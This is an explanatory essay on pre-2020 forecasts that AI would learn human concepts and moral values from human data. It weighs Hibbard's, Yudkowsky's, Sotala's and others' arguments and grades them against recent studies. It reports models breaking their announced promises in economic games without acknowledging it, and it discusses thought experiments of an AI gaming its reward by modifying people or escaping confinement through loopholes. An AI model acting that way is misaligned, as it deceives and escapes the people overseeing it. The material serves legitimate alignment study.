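# Early forecasts that AI would learn human concepts and values from human data

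## What was forecast, and how to grade a forecast

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies train these programs on enormous quantities of human writing. The resulting systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can discuss right and wrong in ordinary language, and they mostly give the answers ordinary people would give. Some researchers expected something like this years earlier. They predicted that a machine trained on data from people would learn roughly the same categories people use, including moral ones such as harm, fairness and promise-keeping. Others doubted this, or thought it was beside the point because a machine could learn exactly what people value and still pursue something else.

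The forecasts up to 2020 came from different lines of thought, from theories of what any good learner will notice to practical plans for training machines on human ratings. They also predicted different things. "AI will learn human values" can mean that a machine will be able to tell a cruel act from a kind one, that it will say which is which when asked, or that it will refrain from cruelty. People who argue over who was right often have different meanings in mind. Grading the forecasts fairly requires breaking the outcome into parts, and understanding those parts requires knowing how a language model is made.

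### How developers make a language model

The program is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a passage of text into a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the first stage, pre-training, a computer goes through a huge collection of documents. At each point, it adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that the writer used next. Nobody labels or explains the documents.

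An early example is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. Human judgement had already shaped that collection, because OpenAI took only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of approval. Collections have since grown much larger. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

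Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use examples to explain how learning to predict words can teach a machine about people. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28 correctly, a network needs some way to multiply. To continue a story, it needs some way to track what the characters believe and want. They gave one of Anthropic's models, which had only been pre-trained, the beginning of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference, which hurts Linda's chances. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They offer their account as a useful mental model and are unsure how complete it is.

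Developers call a network at this stage a base model. It continues whatever text it is given, which is why OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like". Someone who types in a question may get an answer, a list of further questions, or a forum argument about the question.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples or ratings, turns a base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that many developers have since adapted. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, on these examples (about 13,000 prompts). Next, the contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a second network, called a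 reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model generated responses to another 31,000 prompts that had no human answers, and an algorithm raised the probability of responses that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors preferred the output of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. So a small amount of human judgement can have a large effect. But Ouyang and colleagues note that this judgement reflects the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", not human values in general.

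Developers have added stages to training since 2022. After pre-training, Olmo 3 models are trained on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse responses, then with reinforcement learning in which a program can check many of the answers. Pre-training still takes most of the time. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days to build the 32-billion-parameter base model and about 9 days for everything afterwards.

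### Concepts, values and alignment

A concept is an internal way of grouping things that a person or a system uses to recognise new cases and make predictions. New cases test whether a system has learned the right concept, because it can use the right word for the wrong one. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. The paper also borrows a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The gesture fits "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well, and no amount of pointing will show which one the speaker means.

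They argue that shared concepts come before shared values. For example, a young child who believes that the taller glass holds more juice will have trouble agreeing with an adult on how to divide the juice fairly, even if both care about fairness.

Value learning means having a machine infer what people value from data instead of giving it a written definition. Alignment is the wider goal, which also covers how the machine behaves. Rane and colleagues quote one definition that requires AI systems to "act in accordance with our ethical principles and objectives". A machine could learn accurately what people care about and still be unaligned, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it learned.

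### The five claims

With those terms in place, the outcome divides into five claims, each of which a forecaster could have made or rejected without the others.

1. Human data: machines get human concepts from data that people produce, and not from definitions that programmers write by hand.
2. Text prediction: the training that does most of the work is the prediction of text on a very large scale.
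3. Unplanned moral concepts: moral concepts form along the way, although nobody trains for them.
4. Easy access: people can put these concepts to use by asking in plain words, or after light fine-tuning.
5. Adoption: the system acts on the concepts in its own choices.

A forecaster could make some of the claims on this list without making others. Someone who expected a household robot to learn its owner's wishes by watching him made the human-data claim but took no position on text. Also, if a model's moral concepts came entirely from the contractors' rankings, the adoption claim could hold while the claim about unplanned moral concepts failed.

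### Where the claims come apart

Suppose Ana has promised to drive a friend to the airport. Most people would excuse her for breaking the promise if her daughter fell ill that morning, but would blame her for breaking it to accept a better invitation.

The claim about unplanned moral concepts concerns the base model, before anyone has ranked its answers. It holds only if something inside the network separates the two versions, even for stories the network has not seen. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the network's internal numbers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers could separate five kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in all seven base models they examined. Their bar was low, since one criterion was a score above 0.55, where guessing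 gets 0.5. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found that such categories take on a common structure early in pre-training. The average overlap between their internal directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

These categories are broader than promise-keeping, and they may not be moral at all. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines whether models use the same internal mechanisms to judge a theft as they use to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut. A part of the network that changes a model's answer to a moral question could be responding to moral content, to judgements of every kind, or only to a cue word in the question. The researchers built controls for 14 models to distinguish these possibilities. Without such controls, we couldn't tell whether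 a network that marks Ana's second excuse as bad does so in the same way that it marks bad manners.

Even with a real concept of promising, the base model would not be useful to someone who wants advice, because it would continue a story about a cheerful promise-breaker as readily as one about Ana's remorse. Easy access holds if a person can ask whether the excuse is good enough and get a sound reply. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, asked seven models 500 moral questions, 100 of them about whether an excuse for not doing a duty is reasonable. On those 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority of the human annotators 93.9% of the time. Over all 500, the three strongest models matched the majority about 88% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

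Even where the verdicts matched, the models cited grounds such as harm, respect and promise-keeping in different proportions than people did. That gap is easy to exaggerate, because the annotators also disagreed with each other about which principle applied to a duty. Their choices overlapped by only 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.235 between annotators and models.

How light is "light fine-tuning"? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure it. They take the complexity of a task to be the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it, and then let the program call on a trained model:

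C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ the score to reach, θ the model's parameters and P_θ a program with access to them. If the model already contains most of what the task requires, the program can be short. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, so they looked for short programs that work, whose lengths give an upper limit. On some tasks 151 kilobytes were enough, but getting the best performance out of a base model could take megabytes or even gigabytes. Fine-tuned models needed far less. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction-following, so the result bears on moral questions only by analogy. It suggests that a model can have knowledge from pre-training and still need a long program to use it.

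Adoption concerns whether a system keeps its own promises when it would gain by breaking them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models through six games from economics. In one game, each player holds five tokens and may put some into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. The model saw its own public announcement and those of the other players, then chose in private. Averaged over all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without acknowledging it in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was very close to the human majority on excuses, did so at exactly the average rate.

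This is weaker evidence against adoption than it sounds. The experimenters assigned the announcements and instructed each model to maximise its own payoff. Some departures hurt nobody, and the models were less likely to take a profitable one if it would harm the group (38.4% of the time, against 72.9% when it would not). The games do show that a good score on questions about promises does not predict whether a model will keep one.

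Asking the same model both questions about the same case gives a cleaner comparison. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers asked models "Is it right to report?" and, separately, "Do you report?" The second answer is still only a statement of intent, so a full test of adoption has to give the model a chance to act.

### The grading rule

Each forecast gets one of four marks on each of the five claims. A claim is "stated" if the forecaster asserted it in words that a reader at the time would have understood that way. It is "partly stated" if the forecaster asserted a narrower version, offered it as one possibility among several, or wrote something that implies it only with an extra step. It is "absent" if the forecaster took no position, and "denied" if the forecaster argued the opposite. The difference between "absent" and "denied" matters most for the older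 forecasts, because a writer who never thought about text prediction has not ruled it out.

Each mark appears with the forecast's publication date and the confidence the forecaster expressed, as a number if there is one and otherwise in the forecaster's own words. Later clarifications do not change a mark.

The mark records what a forecaster claimed. Whether the claim came true is judged separately, from experiments with language models, because combining the two would reward people for agreeing with the present consensus. A forecaster who denied adoption in 2010 is marked "denied" whatever the models turn out to do, and if adoption fails, that denial was a good forecast.

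A forecast's date matters because the available evidence changed quickly. The first boundary is the announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Forecasters writing before it had hints at most. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces the development from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture how words relate, to pre-trained networks that developers fine-tuned for each task. Among forecasts from this first period, earlier ones are bolder.

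GPT-2 showed that text prediction alone could produce rudimentary translation, summarising and question-answering, but the model was still clumsy. OpenAI reported that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and it scored 70.7% on a test of common-sense reading where people score above 92%. Forecasters writing between February 2019 and May 2020 had seen the method work a little and had to guess how much it would improve.

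The second boundary is the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, published in May 2020. GPT-3 could take on a task from a plain instruction or a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. On a set of trivia questions it got 64.3% right from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, which matched the best model trained for the task under the same conditions. The paper publicly demonstrated much of what the forecasts about text prediction and easy access claimed, so a forecast from the remaining months of 2020 earns less credit. The reduction is smaller for forecasts about unplanned moral concepts and adoption, because the paper's tests ranged from translation to arithmetic but included none of moral judgement.

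## Would a machine trained on examples form human concepts?

Long before anyone could ask a language model about promises, researchers argued about a simpler case. If people showed a machine many examples of something they care about, and it learned to sort those examples correctly, would it sort new cases as people would?

*Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) based its plan for safe AI on the assumption that a machine trained on examples would form human concepts. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, expected intelligent machines within about 100 years. He did not trust written rules to control them, because rules are ambiguous and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Programmers had also failed to build intelligence from hand-written rules, and he saw no reason to expect such rules to work better for controlling it.

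Under Hibbard's plan, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into far more intelligent ones, as the emotions that reward or discourage their behaviour. The intelligent machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use those predictions to choose their actions. Hibbard saw some of the problems, including that a machine that maximised average happiness might find the deaths of unhappy people rewarding. He therefore wanted something closer to a mother's love, which attends to each child.

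Hibbard made two of the five claims eighteen years before GPT-2. Machines would learn a human concept from data about people, and they would act on it because engineers had made it their reward. He took no position on learning from text, and in his proposal engineers would train for the moral concept deliberately.

### Many rules fit the examples

In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face as smiling. If so, a superintelligence that pursued whatever the network classified as smiling might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

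In the email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He thought that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could make it better than people at recognizing human expressions. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the story contradicts itself, because its AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

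Yudkowsky (2006), in a reply with the same title as Hibbard's email, argued that this measures stupidity by distance from one's own wishes. A machine that accepts smiley-faces can still tell them apart from human faces, but its learned category includes both. Because "The AI *is* the code," no part of the machine compares that category with what Hibbard had in mind.

The full argument came in August 2008 from Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*. It has four premises.

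1. Any set of examples fits a vast number of rules, which agree about the examples and disagree about other cases.
2. The examples cannot choose between these rules. What chooses is the learner's own tendency to prefer some rules over others, which researchers call its inductive bias.
3. People use their values to draw the edges of a concept like "smile" or "happiness". Only a learner with similar tendencies will favour the same edges.
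4. A powerful machine will meet or create cases unlike any of its examples.

So a machine can sort every example correctly and still disagree with people on the cases that matter most.

Counting shows why many rules can fit the same examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept divides the images into those it covers and those it doesn't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. With images of only 2 × 2 pixels, there are 16 possible images and 65,536 possible concepts. If someone labels ten of the 16 images, 64 concepts still fit the labels, and exactly half of those concepts cover any given unlabeled image.

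In Yudkowsky's example, a machine is trained on three smiles as positive examples and several frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. It is later shown galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley-faces. Classifying the molecular smiley-faces as smiles fits the training examples exactly as well as excluding them. The same problem arises if someone labels a hundred excuses for breaking promises. The rule "illness in the family excuses a broken promise" might fit them all, but so might "any mention of a relative excuses a broken promise".

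Yudkowsky used the Mona Lisa to show that values shape the edges of a concept. Someone classifying paintings would say that she is smiling, although she is only paint. Hibbard rejected the molecular smiley-face because he knew what he wanted his AI to do, which the pictures did not show. A harder example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not have affected how anyone labeled those pictures.

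To support the premise about new cases, Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it classified another 100 photographs perfectly. On the Pentagon's own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky called the story a parable and said he had never traced it to an original source, so it is weak evidence. Rane and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in a classifier that mistook snow for a wolf.

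Hibbard did not dispute that many rules fit the same examples. That alone doesn't show that a machine would learn the wrong one, because a child also sees a limited number of smiles, which fit just as many rules, and still agrees with her parents about new ones. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on how much a machine's inductive bias differs from a human's. He had no measurement of that difference, but he expected it to be large because human values are complicated and people underestimate how much those values contribute to the meaning of simple words.

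His point about missing considerations also depends on the kind of data. It is persuasive for the labelled pictures Hibbard proposed, but less so for a library, which contains people's arguments about Schiavo and many other cases that photographs could not have covered.

Yudkowsky also objected that making smiles the goal would be a mistake even if the machine learned the concept perfectly. Suppose it counts as smiles exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is strong enough, it can wire human faces into permanent smiles and copy them.

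### What Hibbard conceded

Hibbard came to accept a version of this last objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that an AI built to his plan would raise its own reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still called the argument about smiley-faces an error, though he now considered it moot. So he gave up his original way of turning a learned concept into a goal, but kept his forecast that a machine could learn the concept.

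Hibbard defended that forecast the same year in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Hibbard reasoned that human values are part of the world, so a machine that accurately models the world also models human values. He argued that people learn what their close companions value, and a more intelligent machine should be able to do the same. He concluded that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values.

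Hibbard then compared values to language. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistical patterns from large amounts of real language did better. He suggested that people cannot write down accurate rules for their values either. Seven years before GPT-2, he used the success of learning from text as a reason to learn values from data, but he did not propose learning the values from the text itself.

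Muehlhauser mostly agreed that a superintelligent machine would be capable of learning human values, but objected that "capability does not imply motivation". He argued that very few of the goals such a machine could have involve learning human values and acting on them, and compared hitting one of these by luck to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. By 2012, two people on opposite sides of the debate accepted that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn what people value, but disagreed about whether it would be motivated to act on those values.

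In Hibbard's next design, one agent first learns a model of the world without acting in it, and a second agent takes over only when it has a model of each person's preferences (Hibbard 2019, *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*). He gave a longer account in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). The design assumes that the learned models are accurate, but Yudkowsky's premises call into question whether they would be accurate on new cases.

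### Human genes, human teaching and tolerant networks

The obvious explanation for a child's success with smiles is that she has the same kind of brain as her parents. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, made this point in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They were discussing how to confine an AI that only answers questions. A rule such as "stay within this lead box" is hard to state exactly, so they considered teaching it by telling the AI which behaviour was good and which was bad.

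They doubted that the AI would draw the right lesson. Most people can work out what they should and shouldn't do in new situations, whether or not they then do it, but people share a genetic design that the AI would lack. A child's idea of sharing, for example, comes partly from an inherited tendency to return favours, and a machine without that tendency might form a different idea from the same lessons. This is Yudkowsky's premise about inductive bias, with genes as a source of the human bias. They put it more cautiously, saying only that the right lesson wasn't guaranteed, which left open that feedback might work.

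*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* sets out an argument that Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, first presented in 2014. He argued that the disaster stories all depend on one particular design, in which the AI stores facts and goals as logical statements, calculates which action best satisfies the goals, and treats its conclusion as final. If one statement about happiness is slightly wrong, such an AI puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, the brain chemical associated with reward. Loosemore called the assumption behind this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" because the machine never considers that its reasoning may have misled it.

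Loosemore contrasted this with what he called swarm relaxation, which is close to how neural networks operate. A concept in such a system consists of a very large number of weak constraints that jointly determine an interpretation, so no single error decides the result. He added that nobody had ever built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion humans were examples of the other kind.

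Defending the essay to readers, Loosemore predicted that different systems built from weak constraints would tend to arrive at the same meanings. One correspondent worried that an AI's idea of "giving people a choice" might match the human one on many examples but differ on something like psychological manipulation. Loosemore compared this to meeting a people whose word for "cook" covers rice, bread and tea, and also carving initials on a tree, and he thought it would not happen. He argued that manipulation involves deception, deception is connected to harm, and harm is connected to unfriendliness, so the network of constraints would classify manipulation correctly without anyone having to anticipate the case.

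The correspondent accepted that the usual theory of learning from examples, which gives no assurance about cases unlike the examples, was too pessimistic, but knew of no better theory to rely on. The correspondent thought much of their dispute came down to how far different learning systems would arrive at the same concepts. Loosemore's count of seven billion minds does not settle the question, because all of them have human bodies, genes and childhoods, and so cannot show what a network without any of these would learn.

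Loosemore is more convincing about everyday misunderstanding. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, agreed with him that many of the standard thought experiments mislead. Sotala wrote that an AI that ignored as much context as those stories require would have failed much earlier. Asked to put a red block on a green one, it might write a sonnet, and asked to turn off the lights, it might start moving blocks. Its developers would notice such errors, but only if they came up while the developers were watching. The error in Yudkowsky's molecular smiley-face example couldn't come up until the machine was able to make molecular smiley-faces.

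Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, forecast in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* (2016) that a system taught human values as it grows from below human intelligence to the human level will very likely act on those values once it gets there. This "value learning thesis" assumes that people teach the values consistently and thoroughly, both in the abstract and in their dealings with the system. It also assumes that the system has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.

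This is one of the clearest early statements of the adoption claim. He offered it as a thesis to examine and did not claim to have proved it. The condition about computing power is important because a system with much more than it needed could satisfy its teachers and also pursue something else. The thesis also covers systems only up to the human level, while Yudkowsky's examples involve systems above that level.

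### Sotala's two arguments

Sotala tried to explain why a machine's inductive bias might be close to a human one, and his first argument was about the brain. In his 2015 workshop paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, he noted that an AI may have to act on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights, which nobody can define exactly. He reviewed evidence that the brain forms its concepts with "a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms". If so, engineers might copy the rules, and a machine using them could learn similar concepts from similar experience.

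Sotala was proposing a way to convey a concept without defining it. A reader commenting on *My new paper*, his post about the work, suggested a comparison that he accepted. A teacher can describe the moon in precise detail, or point at it and say "that thing". Pointing works only if the learner tends to pick out the same objects as the teacher, the difficulty Quine illustrated with "gavagai". Sotala proposed to give the machine that tendency by copying the brain's rules.

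Sotala listed several obstacles. Human thought depends on having a body, so a person's concept of a dog may include the movement of throwing a ball for it as well as how a dog looks and sounds. Evolution has left traces in how people think, including the inherited tendencies that Armstrong and colleagues discussed. Concepts are also social, because people settle what a word covers partly among themselves. Finally, researchers need a way to check whether the machine's concepts match human ones. Sotala originally called these "possible complications". A reader pointed out that the paper itself treated them as core problems, and the published summary calls them "major challenges".

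The other argument does not require copying the brain. In *Concept Safety*, a post dated 14 April, Sotala (2015) proposed that for a given task and kind of data, there may be a best way to organise the data, which any good learner will tend to find. People and machines could then reach similar concepts by different methods. His main evidence was word embeddings.

Word embeddings, which came before pre-trained language models, represent each word as a list of numbers, and related words have similar lists. In Sotala's example, a network has to judge whether sentences are valid, accepting "the king sat on his throne" and rejecting "the king sat on her throne". The same distinction applies to men and women, actors and actresses, and thousands of other words. The network could memorise each case separately, but it is more efficient to reserve part of every word's list for gender and use it everywhere.

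This leaves a regular pattern in the numbers. Suppose each word had only two, one for gender and one for royalty. "Man" might be (1, 0), "woman" (−1, 0), "king" (1, 1) and "queen" (−1, 1). Then subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives (−1, 1), which is "queen":

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Real embeddings have many more numbers, programmers don't assign meanings to those numbers, and the answer is only close to "queen". Sotala took the result from 2013 work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues. The same method recovered many other relationships that people recognise, although nobody had trained the network specifically to find them.

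He also described experiments that put pictures and words into the same space, so that a picture of a dog lands near the word "dog". Researchers left cats out of the training pictures, then gave the system a picture of a cat. It landed roughly among the words for cats. Yudkowsky's counting argument gives no reason to expect a system to place a new kind of case where a person would, as this one did. The researchers had used whatever methods worked, without trying to imitate the brain.

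### The objection he called fair

Sotala raised the obvious objection himself. Researchers had built these word spaces from human language in order to predict human sentences, so of course the systems divided up the world as people do. The results therefore did not show that an AI learning for itself, with its own faculties, would form similar concepts. Sotala called this "a fair criticism" and claimed only that the results were "mildly suggestive".

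He answered that people's feedback contains a hidden structure, which is the way they understand the world. When they mark sentences as valid or invalid, the network extracts that structure from their answers and applies it to new sentences. In the same way, if people told an AI which actions counted as leaving its box, the AI could learn the way of looking at the world that their answers imply.

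The AI he had in mind was an autonomous agent that would learn through its own activity while people commented on its behaviour. He treated a system that learned from text as evidence about that agent, and did not consider that the text-trained system might itself grow into the AI that people worried about. His objection is striking in retrospect because it describes GPT-3 well, including its prediction of human sentences. The weakness he conceded in his evidence was close to the reason why later systems had human concepts. He stated the human-data claim, with hedges, and knew of the text-prediction result, but he did not forecast that AI would learn human concepts mainly through text prediction.

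The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, recommended $20,000 for Sotala to continue in this direction. Its record of the grant, *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning* (2023), was posted years after the work began. He planned to apply deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, to what he called moral concepts. So he expected that such networks could learn these concepts if someone set out to teach them.

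### A test between brains and machines

As a way to check whether a machine's concepts match human ones, Sotala borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to compare two brain states. They scan people looking at apples and bananas, and train a classifier to tell from the scan which fruit a person sees. Then they scan the same people touching the fruit. If the classifier can tell apples from bananas in the new scans better than chance, without any training on touch, the two patterns of brain activity must have something in common.

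A 2011 study by Svetlana Shinkareva and colleagues did something similar with pictures and written names of tools and dwellings. A classifier trained on brain scans of people viewing the pictures could identify the category when they read the words, and vice versa. The researchers then trained it on scans of every participant but one reading the words, and tested it on scans of the remaining participant looking at the pictures. This worked reliably for 8 of the 12 participants, so people's concepts seemed to have a partly shared form.

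Sotala proposed the same comparison between a person and an AI. Researchers would record the person's brain activity and the AI's internal activity as each processed the same set of concepts, then look for a translation that maps one set of recordings onto the other. If the translation could take the brain activity for "cat" and find the AI's activity for "cat", the person and the AI probably organised their concepts in similar ways. Researchers could also train the AI to be more similar, by requiring that a classifier built on human brain scans also work on the AI's internal activity. Neuroscientists have since compared language models with brain recordings.

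The test would not have fully answered Yudkowsky. Tools and dwellings are concrete and familiar, so agreement about them is weak evidence of how a system will distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The test also covers only cases the researchers thought of.

### Do good learners converge?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who wrote about neuroscience and AI, thought Sotala had been too timid. He commented on the post that agreement between learners was "beyond just a hypothesis". He argued that any combination of data, goal and limits on computing power has one best solution, although it may have many equivalent forms. Real learners never quite reach it, but the range of possible solutions narrows towards a single one as they get closer. A human brain and a machine that are both good at the same task should therefore end up with much the same concepts.

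Sotala accepted the general idea but had two doubts about applying it to people. The best way to organise information in living cells may not be the best way in a digital computer, and evolution may not have brought the brain close to the best organisation. He cited evidence that people combine sight and touch almost perfectly when judging an object, but he expected the brain to do badly at evolutionarily recent tasks such as abstract mathematics.

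Cannell answered with an example from vision, where an early stage of processing in the brain detects small edges at different angles. Machine vision systems that learn from natural images usually develop very similar edge detectors in their first layer. He also believed that the cortex, the outer part of the brain, starts with largely random connections and uses one general method to learn everything from vision to physics, so the brain's organisation comes mostly from data rather than evolution.

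Sotala granted that there was good evidence for one general learning method. But people seem to have specialised abilities for understanding other people, which autism can impair. Evolution may at least have adjusted the general method for the tasks that mattered most to human ancestors. Cannell thought that specialised abilities develop by themselves through learning, and that genes hold too little information to specify more than a rough plan of the brain.

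The argument from a single best solution is weaker than it looks because some problems have several best solutions that are not equivalent. Learners that do equally well on one set of data can differ on the next, which is Yudkowsky's premise that many rules can fit the same data. The argument also holds only when the goal is the same, and one reader asked whether anyone knew what evolution had optimised the brain for, so that engineers could give a machine the same goal. Cannell's example of edge detectors is evidence for the argument, but visual edges are a property of light falling on objects. If Yudkowsky is right that people's values set the boundaries of moral concepts, a learner could agree with people about everything in a photograph and disagree about what counts as a fair share.

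Cannell also suggested that engineers could read a machine's concepts by attaching a language network to the AI and training it to describe the AI's internal state in sentences. The AI would then have a constant inner monologue that they could save to a text file. Sotala pointed out that the AI's concepts would keep changing, so the language network would need retraining on concepts nobody had identified yet. Cannell proposed training everything together. His idea comes close to the easy-access claim, although he imagined language as an extra part attached to an agent. In the same discussion, he argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, over whether learned values could become a machine's goal.

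### Concepts that people do not have

Agreement might also be temporary. In the next post in his series, Sotala supposed that a machine begins with human concepts and then develops new ones. He drew on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who describes a concept as a region in a space of basic qualities such as brightness, weight or height. Learning often adds a new quality to this space. The child who misjudges the juice in Rane and colleagues' example has not yet learned that volume is separate from height.

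Creatures living on a flat surface might draw a rectangle around a forbidden area, then discover that space also has height. Their rule doesn't settle whether the walls go up for ever or the area has a roof, because they had no idea of height when they made it. Landowners faced this question when aeroplanes arrived, and courts and legislatures eventually decided that ownership stopped at a certain height. Similarly, an AI that had to stay in a box might come to understand quantum mechanics so well that it found a way out that broke no rule in its new terms.

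This problem arises even if everything Cannell claimed is true at the human level. A machine and its teachers could agree on every case the teachers can describe, and the machine could then notice a difference they have no words for. The example of landowners shows that people face the same problem and solve it by arguing until they reach a decision. A machine that had learned only the old boundary could not look up the answer, because people had not yet decided it.

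### Forecasts from 2019

By 2019, researchers could look inside much stronger networks. That year Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, told AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, that he expected more powerful systems to become easier to understand, because they would probably use features that people also use. A feature is a property that some part of a network responds to, such as a wheel or a floppy ear. This is a form of the convergence argument, but unlike Cannell, Shah tied agreement with human concepts to the system's ability, so a weak network's strange concepts would not count against his forecast.

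The same year, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, published an account of the views of Chris Olah, who was then studying the insides of image classifiers at OpenAI. Sotala had relied on Olah's explanation of word embeddings in 2015. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Olah expected networks near human ability to have crisp concepts that people recognise, but thought that beyond that level their concepts might become increasingly alien.

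Under Olah's curve, Loosemore and Cannell would be right about machines at around the human level, while Sotala's problem of alien concepts would return above it. The curve was a rough picture based mainly on experience with images, and Olah did not claim to know where it turns. Neither he nor Shah was forecasting moral concepts in particular. An image classifier can learn a crisp idea of a wheel from pictures of wheels, but pictures contain very little about why Ana's daughter's illness is a good excuse and a better invitation is a bad one.

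## Human writing as a source of meaning and values

Before large language models, researchers had two reasons to expect machines to learn from human writing. First, to predict the next part of a text well, a system has to learn about the things the text describes. Second, people write about what others do and whether they approve of it, so written records contain evidence of human values. Novels, letters and newspapers are also full of things that pictures rarely convey, such as excuses.

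Someone can believe either of these ideas without the other. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, worked out the idea about prediction but did not discuss values. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the idea about the record but expected machines to use the record by a method other than prediction. Together, the two ideas imply the claim about unplanned moral concepts, that a system trained to predict enough writing will learn what people approve of even if nobody sets out to teach it.

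### What it takes to guess the next word

Take the sentence "Ana left the ice cream on the kitchen table in July, and when she came back it had ___." A program that knows only English grammar can tell that a past participle should come next. If it divides its probability evenly among 1,000 of them, "melted" gets 1 in 1,000. A program that has also learned that ice cream is frozen, that kitchens are warm in July and that frozen things melt in the warmth might give "melted" 1 in 2. Researchers measure how badly a prediction did in bits:

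bits = log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability the program gave to the word that actually came next. The first program's loss on "melted" is about 10 bits, and the second's is 1 bit. Training a language model lowers its average loss over all its text, and any internal machinery that captures facts about heat and summer helps lower it.

A program could also predict "melted" just by learning that the word often appears near "ice cream". That shortcut fails if Ana leaves the ice cream outside a cabin in Lapland in January. Text prediction therefore rewards knowledge mainly where such shortcuts fail, which depends on how varied the text is and how well the program already predicts it.

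### Compression as a test for AI

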